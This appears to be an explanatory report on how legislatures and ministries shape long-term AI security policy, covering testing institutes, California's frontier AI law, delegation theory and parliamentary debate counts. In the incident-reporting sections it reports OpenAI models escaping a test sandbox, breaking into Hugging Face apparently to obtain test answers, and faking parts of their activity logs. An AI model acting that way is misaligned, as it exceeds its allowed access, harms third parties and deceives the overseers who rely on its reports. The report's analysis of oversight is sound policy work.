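# The role of national legislatures in setting long-term AI security policy

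## What legislatures and ministries each do in AI policy

Legislatures and government ministries both make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). A legislature is the elected or appointed body that passes laws, approves spending and questions the government, such as the US Congress or the British Parliament. The executive is the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the departments and agencies they direct. Most AI policy starts in the executive, where officials write strategies and guidance, test AI systems, negotiate with companies and draft bills. Legislators decide which of these plans become law, and they can also propose their own.

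Long-term AI security means protection against severe harms from AI that are irreversible or may take years to appear, above all loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

One question in AI policy is whether to allow AI that builds better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of lawmakers in November 2026 that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, 2026). California has the first US state law on frontier AI safety, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists self-improving AI among the problems the state has yet to deal with.

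A House of Commons committee concluded in November 2026 that British officials lack the power to halt unsafe AI development. It proposed a regulator that could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of models while testing how well they could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

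### The tools of each branch

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, has described how a parliament could use its ordinary powers for AI safety. Members could pass laws requiring licensing or independent audits. They could also summon company leaders, request safety records, cross-examine experts and check that regulators have enough money.

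| Legislature's tool | Who starts it | How public it is | Usual time | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Ministers or individual legislators | Text, debates and votes are public | Months to years | Hard: takes another law, or a court ruling |
| Money | The executive asks, the legislature approves | Budgets and votes are public | Yearly | At the next budget |
| Questions | Any member of a parliament; members of Congress use letters and hearings | Question and answer are public | Days to weeks | An answer binds nobody |
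| Inquiries | A committee | Evidence and report are mostly public | Months | The government can reject the recommendations |
| Hearings | A committee, usually its chair | Mostly public, closed for secret material | Days to weeks | No binding result |
| Debate | Government, opposition or ordinary members | Fully public | Hours | No binding result |
| Approval of treaties | The executive, after it signs | The approval is public, the negotiation mostly private | Weeks in Britain, often years in the US Senate | The executive can usually withdraw after notice |

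A ministry can do more without asking anyone else.

| Ministry's tool | Who starts it | How public it is | Usual time | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A minister or president | Drafting is private, the result public | Months | Easy: a successor can replace it |
| Guidance | A department or agency | Usually public, sometimes after consultation | Weeks to months | Easy: the agency can withdraw it |
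| Testing body | A minister | Many findings stay private | Months | Easy, unless a statute protects the body |
| Procurement (government buying) | The department that needs the product | Partly public | Months | When the contract ends or the buying rules change |
| Voluntary agreement | Ministers and companies | Talks are private, the text often public | Weeks to months | Easy: either side can leave |
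| Government bill | A minister | Public once the minister introduces it | Months to years | Easy before it passes, hard afterwards |

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The agreement shows the appeal of the ministry's tools, because it needed no vote in Congress, and their weakness, because a company can leave it without breaking the law.

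Ministers can also keep most of the control over international agreements. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. If the compact is a treaty, the government will have to lay it before Parliament. If it is a political declaration, Parliament can debate it but has no formal power to delay it.

The two branches overlap in law-making. Legislatures often delegate details to a minister or an agency, and they often rewrite what the executive sends them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the AI Act define AI by a list of techniques in an annex that officials could update. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) recounts in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the draft missed generative AI, which produces text and images, because policymakers were not yet thinking about it. The European Parliament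 rejected the annex, and the final law has a general definition instead.

### Parliamentary and presidential systems

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government holds office because a majority in the elected house supports it, and ministers normally sit in Parliament. Their bills usually pass, and bills they oppose usually fail, because their own party holds most of the votes. Legislators can still embarrass ministers by questioning them. Burnham, for example, made his remarks on self-improving AI to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister.

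In a presidential system, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, so opposing parties can control them. This will be the case in the United States from January 2027, because the president is a Republican and Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies and the administration using subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents).

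Those majorities are enough to run investigations but not to override a president's veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Divided government in Washington therefore tends to give Congress more reason to question the executive and less chance of passing anything the president dislikes. By contrast, a British government with a secure majority can legislate quickly on AI if it decides to.

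### How a bill becomes law

A few terms come up in almost every account of an AI bill:

- Second reading: the first debate and vote on a bill's general principles in the British Parliament.
- Committee stage: the point at which members examine a bill clause by clause and amend it. In Congress this normally comes before the full house debates the bill, and most bills get no further.
- Upper house: the second chamber, such as the House of Lords or the US Senate, which normally has to agree to the same text. The Lords can delay most bills but cannot block them for good.
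- Filibuster: a minority's use of unlimited debate in the US Senate to hold up a bill, which usually takes 60 votes to end.
- Veto: a president's or governor's refusal to sign a bill, which the legislature can override only with a larger majority.

A bill on building permits, unrelated to AI safety, went through several of these stages in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) reports that senators voted 70 to 27 to move it forward and later passed it 62 to 33. The bill then needed the House's approval, and any change there would send it back to the Senate. British bills can also go back and forth between the two Houses, which members call "ping-pong".

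A bill's chances also depend on who sponsors it. A private member's bill comes from a legislator who is not a minister, and few such bills become law in Britain. Members often use them to draw attention to a subject and pressure the government, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains.

### The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart

The British and American governments each have a body that tests frontier AI. Ministers and officials created both without a law defining their duties.

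Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023. In May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its "red team" attacks AI systems to find their weak points. In one session the newspaper watched, experts sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute reports such results to the companies so they can fix the faults. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

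AISI has no legal right to see any model. It relies on companies for access, and for a time the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026. Its mission can change just as easily. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change took effect the same day, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

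The Biden administration founded the American body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Commerce Department. The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The new term is confusing because superintelligence elsewhere means AI that surpasses people in most fields, while the US government now uses it for AI of any kind.

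The centre writes guidelines, signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget by the Associated Press's estimate. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. However, NIST's website now carries an assessment of a Chinese model released that month. In October officials planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

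Congress had not formally authorized the centre as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A Senate bill to authorize it cleared committee in 2024 but went no further, and its sponsors reintroduced it in February 2026, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported. A House bill to do the same, by Republican Jay Obernolte, passed the science committee unanimously in June 2026. It would provide $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

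Obernolte argues for continuity, calling it "unhealthy" for each administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect. It would not by itself protect the centre's head from dismissal, and Congress would still have to approve its funding each year.

### Reporting serious incidents, by law and by ministry

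California's legislature and British ministers have both considered whether to require AI developers to report serious incidents. California is only a state, but Congress has not imposed such a duty, and California's law has already been proposed, passed and put into use.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and the government checks those disclosures.

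Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on that advice. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0, but business groups objected and legislators narrowed it before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some types of incident reportable only if they caused harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

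California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must give legislators an anonymized summary each year.

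At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the emergency office said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had been killed or injured, but one category in the law requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to bring out such behaviour. It is debatable whether the incident fits this category, because OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and outside investigators later found that the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

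The hearing at least put the gap on the public record. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal. Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But legislators had removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department sends legislators recommendations, and they must pass any change themselves.

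In Britain, the proposal came from AI minister Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure, he promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that had already reached the House of Lords. The amendments would deal with "serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Including near misses would cover much that California's law leaves out, and by amending a bill already in Parliament, ministers would avoid waiting for a new one.

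The commitment was weaker than the headlines suggested. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Mandatory reporting was still under consideration, and might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. Ministers would have to propose an amendment, both Houses would have to accept it, and someone would need powers to collect the reports and penalise anyone who fails to send them. In November the Commons committee still included the lack of mandatory reporting among the ten weaknesses it listed.

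How useful a reporting duty is could depend on who must report. Hugging Face knew in July that something had broken into its systems, but OpenAI was the one that identified the attacker as OpenAI's own models. If the duty had applied only to victims, the authorities would have received a report of the break-in that didn't identify its source.

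## What political theory predicts about legislatures and long-term risk

Political scientists have long asked when a legislature should decide policy itself and when it should leave the decision to ministers. They developed their answers for taxes, tariffs, pensions and spy agencies, mostly before frontier AI existed. Their arguments still apply to AI because they show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but theory alone can't establish how often real parliaments meet those assumptions.

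### Four reasons to involve a legislature

The most basic reason for legislatures to set this policy is consent. A company that loses control of a powerful model could harm people who never used its products, so representatives whom those people can vote out should arguably decide how much risk to accept. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod opposes broad delegation on similar grounds, as Epstein and O'Halloran recount in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999). When Congress leaves the hard choices to an agency, its members never vote on the costs, and voters can't hold them responsible.

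But presidents also answer to voters, and Epstein and O'Halloran expect a president, who answers to the whole country, to resist narrow interests better than a representative who answers to one district. They point to the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, in which Congress wrote exact rates into the law and largely let the affected industries supply them. A defender of legislatures can reply that a president or prime minister speaks for the side that won, while a legislature also seats the side that lost, and that a recorded vote shows who accepted the risk. That reply doesn't apply to foreigners or people not yet born, who have no vote for either branch.

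Legislators also have to give their reasons in public. Ministers can settle a testing agreement with a company in private, but members who vote for a bill have to defend it in front of opponents. Sceptics answer that much of this debate is for show. The political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress work mainly to be re-elected, which leads them to advertise themselves, take positions and claim credit.

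Oversight hearings can change what officials do even when they are held for show. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that they have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave, although Congress is poorly designed for holding them.

Opposition members, unlike a ministry, have a motive to look for faults the government would prefer to overlook. The same motive can also wreck scrutiny. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) describes how the committees that oversee US intelligence agencies made almost all their decisions with bipartisan support until the 1980s, when they split over covert action in Nicaragua. The partisanship got worse in the 1990s, and a nominee to run the CIA withdrew in 1997 after a bitter hearing.

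Agreement between the parties does not guarantee good scrutiny either. Johnson calls the period from 2002 an era of "congressional acquiescence". Whether the opposition has powers of its own seems to matter more. In 2003 Henry Waxman, then a senior Democrat in the House minority, asked the White House about its handling of a claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. He got a response only after the Republican majority also wrote, according to Grossman and Simon's *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008).

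The fourth reason is that laws outlast governments. The British technology secretary could change the AI Security Institute's name and remit in a day because no statute prevented it. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that today's majority can protect a policy from tomorrow's by writing an agency's duties in "excruciating detail". Moe thought this protection did agencies serious harm, because the cumbersome structures it creates make them worse at their jobs.

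A detailed rule about AI may be out of date before it takes effect. Bar-Siman-Tov summarises work by Stanley Greenstein and Mauro Zamboni, who distinguish four ways to make rules for a new technology. A legislature can write the rules into a statute, delegate them to an agency, leave gaps for the courts to fill, or let private bodies set standards. The EU's AI Act combines statute, agencies and private standards. Greenstein and Zamboni think this mix will produce inconsistent rules and make it unclear who is politically responsible for them. They would prefer a single EU agency for AI.

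Moe's problem is smaller if the law fixes what should last, such as an agency's existence, duties and powers, and leaves technical thresholds to the agency. The legislature then has to decide how much to delegate.

### When a legislature should delegate

The usual argument for leaving many of the details to an agency is expertise. Members of Congress and their staff cannot run the tests that an agency can. Epstein and O'Halloran compare the choice to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it. A legislature can write the details itself, or it can delegate them and accept that the agency may want something different.

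A simple version of their model makes the trade-off exact. Let the outcome be the amount of AI risk the public ends up with, on a scale where zero is the amount the legislature wants. A negative number means that the rules were stricter than the danger justified. The outcome depends on how lenient the rules are (the policy, *p*) and how dangerous the technology turns out to be (the shock, *w*):

outcome = *p* + *w*

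The shock is equally likely to be any number between −*R* and *R*, and only the minister sees it before choosing a policy. The minister also wants an outcome of *b*, while the legislature wants zero. Each side's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from its goal, so missing by 2 gives four times the loss of missing by 1.

If the legislature writes the rule itself, it has to do so without seeing the shock, *w*. Its best choice is then *p* = 0, which makes the outcome equal to *w*. Its average loss is the average of *w*², which is *R*²/3.

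If the legislature delegates, the minister sees the shock and cancels it by choosing *p* = *b* − *w*, so the outcome is always *b* and the legislature loses *b*². It should therefore delegate when *b*² is smaller than *R*²/3, that is, when *b* is less than about 0.58 times *R*.

With *R* = 3, the average loss from legislating alone is 3. The loss from delegating is 1 if *b* = 1, so the legislature should delegate, and 4 if *b* = 2, so it should legislate. If the legislature gains enough expertise of its own to halve *R*, the average loss from legislating alone falls to 0.75, and it should then legislate at *b* = 1 too. Independent advice, for example from a parliamentary research office, can therefore change who should make the decision as well as how well they make it.

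Real laws usually fall between the two extremes. Epstein and O'Halloran cite a farm law that lets officials set support prices, but only between 60% and 90% of a benchmark. In the model, the legislature can set a ceiling on leniency, which amounts to a minimum safety standard, and let the minister choose any policy up to that ceiling. If *b* is no larger than *R*, the best ceiling is *R* − *b* and the average loss is *b*² − 2*b*³/(3*R*).

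| Uncertainty (*R*) | Difference in goals (*b*) | Loss if the legislature writes the rule | Loss if the minister decides freely | Loss if the minister decides above a minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.22 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.56 |

The minimum standard does best in every row. When *b* = 2, for instance, it makes the minister stricter than they would like in two cases out of three, and still lets them tighten the rules when the technology proves dangerous.

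Epstein and O'Halloran predicted that Congress would delegate more on complex subjects, more to a president of its own party, and more when the responsible committee's views differ from those of the rest of the chamber. They tested this on 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. On average, 28% of a law's main provisions gave the executive some discretion. After allowing for procedural limits, such as deadlines and appeals, they put the average discretion at 18%. Congress seldom gave the executive unlimited discretion in these laws, and more than half of them required officials to report on what they did.

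Britain fits the model less well. Ministers there draft most of the bills that determine how much discretion they have, so they partly make the choice that belongs to the legislature in the model.

*Delegating Powers*, by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, uses airline safety as an example of a subject that suits delegation to agencies. It is technical, politicians get little credit when planes land safely, Congress and the president both want fewer accidents, and failures are easy to see. Congress writes tax law in great detail, by contrast, because members gain from handing out tax breaks themselves. AI security is as technical as airline safety and brings politicians as little credit. But ministers competing for AI investment may not want the same level of caution as legislators, and many failures happen inside companies, where outsiders can't see them.

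### What the model leaves out

The model has a single decision, so speed doesn't matter in it. But the technology keeps changing after the vote, and a rule that suited last year's systems may not suit this year's. Callander and Krehbiel built a later model that adds change over time and the supermajorities a legislature may need to pass a law. A legislature that finds it hard to revise its own rules has more reason to let someone else adjust them. It can also give an agency emergency powers before there is an emergency. The regulator that a Commons committee proposed in November 2026 would have such powers, since it could pause risky training without a new law.

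Using squared losses also assumes that a country can absorb every mistake and average it out. Suppose instead that any outcome above 2.5 is an irreversible catastrophe, with *R* = 3 and *b* = 2 as before. A rule set at zero then leads to catastrophe one time in twelve. The legislature can remove that danger by making the rule half a unit stricter. This raises its average squared loss from 3 to 3.25, still less than the 4 it would lose by delegating.

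If the threshold for catastrophe is 1.5, delegating to the same minister is far worse, because the minister aims for 2 and passes the threshold every time. A minister with *b* = 1 would never pass it. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore an argument for caution, but it is an argument for legislating only if the minister's tolerance for risk exceeds the threshold.

The assumption that ministers see the shock may be the one that fits AI worst. Companies know more than ministers about their own models, especially before release, and OpenAI, not a government, traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own testing. If the minister can only narrow the shock to half its original range, the loss from delegating is *b*² + 0.75 when *R* = 3. The legislature should then delegate only if *b* is below 1.5, compared with about 1.7 when the minister sees everything. If the minister knows no more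 than the legislature, delegation has no advantage. A law that forces companies to disclose test results to a ministry can therefore make delegation more worthwhile.

The model also assumes that the legislature knows *b*. In practice, a legislature usually has to infer a minister's goals from the minister's actions, so it needs some way to observe those actions.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

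*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for a legislature to oversee the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature examines a sample of agencies' actions on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage new ones. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for complaints from citizens and interest groups, after setting up rules that let them examine agencies' decisions and seek a remedy.

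Fire alarms require few resources from legislatures because the people who suffer from a decision do most of the monitoring and usually know the subject well. They also suit politicians. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who pointed out in the 1980s that routine oversight takes time and wins few votes, while a scandal brings headlines. However, Johnson cites data from Joel Aberbach, another political scientist, showing that patrols had become more common than responses to alarms in the areas of domestic policy Aberbach studied. Aberbach attributed this to voters losing faith in government and rewarding members for checking it.

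A lack of complaints is hard to interpret. If officials fear a hearing, they may behave so well that nobody complains, and Congress will look idle while being in full control. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, reports that some US intelligence officials talk of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning that the prospect of a hearing can stop them from doing something. But there will also be no complaints if nobody outside knows what officials are doing.

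For long-term AI security, the main problem with waiting for complaints is that the first one may come too late. Fire alarms work when an outsider notices a harm while there is still time to repair it and prevent a repeat. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met that condition, since the victim noticed and the damage was limited. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down would not meet it, because complaints made afterwards couldn't restore what people had lost.

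Defenders of fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators act when others report problems, could argue that small failures usually come before large ones, so a legislature can learn from near misses if companies have to report them. This is a good argument for reporting duties, but it assumes that the small failures resemble the large one, which could be wrong for an AI system that behaves well until it can resist correction. A legislature would also have no near miss to learn from if the first attempt at serious misuse succeeded.

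"Police patrol" oversight, which means routinely checking for problems, doesn't depend on someone being harmed first. For AI, it would include regular testing of models before release, inspections of companies' security, and hearings scheduled in advance. Legislators can create an agency to do the technical work. They would then have to check routinely on the agency, which is easier than testing models but helps them just as little in elections.

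### Secrecy and the power of the executive

Spy agencies are a useful precedent for AI oversight, because legislators had to supervise technical work they couldn't discuss in public. For a long time they barely tried to supervise it. In 1973, when the head of the CIA offered Senator John Stennis a full account of its operations abroad, Stennis answered, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

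Johnson dates the change to late 1974, 27 years after the CIA's creation, when *The New York Times* published allegations that the agency had spied on people inside the United States. Congress passed a law tightening control of covert action, opened an investigation and set up permanent intelligence committees. White House staff still deceived the committees' leaders in the 1980s, telling them in person that a secret network supporting rebels in Nicaragua did not exist. A Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the network in 1986.

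Grossman and Simon explain why secrecy disables fire alarms in particular. Journalists, academics and interest groups can't complain about programmes they have never heard of, and officials who leak risk their careers. The opposition can't stir up public pressure, because its members aren't allowed to reveal what they have learned. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that other congressional committees get help from watchdog groups, think tanks and reporters, whereas the intelligence committees work largely alone. Congress's control of funding, normally its strongest weapon, is also harder to use, because the committees that write the agencies' budgets often can't see the classified details, and the intelligence committees that can see them don't control the budgets.

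Zegart, a political scientist, blames Congress more than the executive for weak oversight of intelligence agencies. Of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008, only two had ever worked in an intelligence agency, whereas veterans typically make up a third or more of the armed services committees. The House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. The House limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. According to Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate committee, a member could spend half of an eight-year stint learning the basics. Each house set its limit in its own rules and could have lifted it at any time.

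If Zegart is right, a legislature can repair much of the damage itself by keeping members on a committee longer and hiring expert staff. It can also give a few members access to secret material. But those members can't tell voters what they know, so the legislature learns more but is less able to give the public reasons and obtain the informed consent that justified involving it. Publishing the committee's conclusions and keeping only the dangerous details secret would partly solve this problem.

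AI is more open to scrutiny than espionage, because outside researchers can test released models and newspapers cover the companies closely. But companies guard models still in development as trade secrets, and governments may classify what they learn about them. These models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before, so legislators face the most secrecy about the models for which early warning would help most.

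In the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy warns that AI may also strengthen the executive because governments are adopting it faster than the bodies that check them. Officials could analyse far more information than before, while legislators struggle to understand decisions made with opaque software. De Vrieze recommends that parliaments adopt similar tools and train their members and staff to use them.

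This is a prediction, and De Vrieze doesn't measure any shift in power. But parliaments did start from a low base, as Bar-Siman-Tov cites a global survey published in 2024 that found only nine legislatures using AI. In the delegation model, a ministry with better tools sees more of the shock, which makes delegation more attractive, and a legislature without them finds it harder to tell whether the minister is pursuing its goals. However, cheap, readily available tools could narrow the gap, because a committee with ten staff has more to gain from fast analysis than a department with thousands.

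### Short terms and long-term costs

Elections give politicians a reason to favour benefits that voters will notice soon. *Future Publics* (MacKenzie, 2013) lists four common explanations for short-sighted policy in democracies: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful groups with short-term interests, and future people's lack of political power.

Electoral pressure to think short-term is an argument against legislatures only if other policymakers face less of it, and ministers face elections too. A US senator's term is six years, longer than a president's four. A British minister can lose the job in a reshuffle long before the next election, and usually won't be in the same post when a ten-year policy produces results. Career officials stay longer, but they take instructions from ministers. The objection applies most clearly to US House members, who face voters every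 two years.

In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) asks when elected governments accept short-term sacrifices for long-term benefits, and identifies three obstacles. The first is electoral risk, because voters have limited attention. They notice when a rule delays a popular AI product, but rarely credit a government for preventing a disaster. The second is the difficulty of prediction. Legislators can't be sure that a burdensome rule will bring the promised safety, and AI researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. The third is institutional capacity, here the ability to pass a measure despite opposition from companies that would lose money from it.

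Jonathan Boston, a scholar of public policy, calls the tendency to neglect the future a "presentist bias". He regards it as deliberate and calculated, according to a summary by FDSD, a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development. If so, better information alone will not change how legislators behave. They will also need a political reward for acting early, or rules that make them consider the future whether or not doing so wins votes.

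In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed research institutions inside government, assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future and, most radically, a legislative chamber to represent future generations. Future people couldn't remove a representative who misjudged their interests, so the chamber's members could pass off their own opinions as those of posterity. Giving the chamber power only to delay bills and demand reasons would limit the harm if it were wrong, but would also limit how much it could achieve.

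AI security may need such devices less than nuclear waste policy does, because many of the people at risk are alive now and can vote. The closer the danger is, the less legislators need to care about distant generations to act, and the more Jacobs's problems of attention and prediction matter.

### The dispute over distant and present harms

Some critics think policymakers already worry too much about the distant future. The Brussels think tank CEPS published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) shortly after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The piece argues that longtermists, who believe positively influencing the long-term future should be a top priority, would rather discuss hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI now used in hiring, healthcare and public administration.

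Much of CEPS's argument concerns discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Policymakers discount partly because money has other uses in the meantime and partly because a predicted effect may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists set the discount rate at zero, so that the huge number of possible future people outweighs everyone alive. It says this leads them to pursue human survival above all and neglect education, jobs and the environment. CEPS adds that they overlook other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and climate change, which AI might help to prevent.

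This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons that way, but the case for AI security doesn't depend on a zero discount rate. At 3% a year, a loss of 100 counts as 86 if it happens in five years and 23 if it happens in fifty. Discounting nearly erases a loss five hundred years away but makes little difference to one that could arrive within a decade, so a legislator who gives future generations no special weight can still want protection against an engineered pandemic in 2030. For dangers that close, the argument is about probability, which an analyst can estimate separately from timing.

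CEPS's argument about trade-offs is stronger. Rules that slow AI down may also delay medical research and other benefits, and a legislature should count that loss. In the delegation model, the loss is the extra quarter-point the legislature gave up for a stricter rule, which is worthwhile only if the threat of catastrophe is real and the rule would prevent it.

CEPS offers little evidence that concern about distant risks crowds out rules for present harms. It mentions the distraction only in passing, and it concludes that alarm about extinction did not sway the EU's negotiators. The law they agreed on covers AI in hiring and public services and also puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Some measures address both present and distant risks. For example, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection can help reveal a discriminatory hiring tool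 or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Crowding out could still happen in less visible ways, because committees have limited time and agencies have limited staff. Britain is a partial example. Concern about security displaced attention to a present harm when the AI Security Institute's 2025 remit left out bias, although the institute's security work also covers current crime and cyberattacks. A minister made the decision and did not need a vote. If a statute had listed bias among the institute's duties, the government would have had to ask Parliament to remove it, and members who disagreed could have argued against the change first.

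## Counts of parliamentary activity and surveys of lawmakers

Legislators have limited time, so it matters how much they spend on AI and which of its dangers they discuss. Researchers have counted speeches, bills and other parliamentary activity, and have surveyed lawmakers about their views. These methods cover far more legislators than close reading of debates could. But counts don't show whether a speech had any effect, and survey results describe only the lawmakers who responded.

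### How often AI comes up

The largest count, in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The speeches come from official records in countries including Kenya, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The 33 countries are not a random sample, because Chueri and Törnberg included those whose records they could split into individual speeches. They used debates of the full lower house, or of the only house in single-chamber parliaments, and left out procedural remarks, committee hearings and upper houses such as the House of Lords.

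A search of the speeches in each language for words connected with AI, automation and related technologies returned 19,411 matches. The share of speeches with a match rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

Those figures may overstate how much legislators discuss AI. Chueri and Törnberg made the search broad because they could discard false matches later but couldn't recover speeches it had missed. They then sorted the matches only to find speeches about their subject, AI's effect on work, so the 1.70% can still include speeches that are about older kinds of automation or that mention AI once in passing.

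The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to classify all 19,411 speeches, and it identified 5,317 as being about work. The model's labels matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538 test speeches, and a second coder's on 85.8% of another 190 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Speeches on work made up 18.0% of the AI matches in 2023 and 33.8% in 2026.

Multiplying the two sets of percentages gives the share of all speeches that connected AI with work, which rose from 0.19% to 0.57%. That rise accounts for about 60% of the total increase in the share of speeches about AI. The share on all other AI subjects combined, including long-term security, rose only from 0.87% to 1.13%.

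Bar-Siman-Tov summarises a longer series from Stanford University's AI Index, which counts legislative proceedings containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 75 countries and territories. There were 1,889 in 2024, an average of about 25 per country or territory. The total was 21.3% higher than a year earlier and over nine times as high as in 2016. A passing mention counts as much as a day-long debate, and without the total number of proceedings nobody can tell what share of parliamentary time AI took up.

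### How parties differ

Parties in the 33 parliaments discuss AI in relation to work about equally often but describe it very differently. The radical left presented AI as a threat to workers in about nine in ten of its speeches that expressed a clear view. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right presented it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third, with some speeches presenting it as both. Social democrats presented it as a threat and as an opportunity at similar rates, and Greens presented it more often as a threat.

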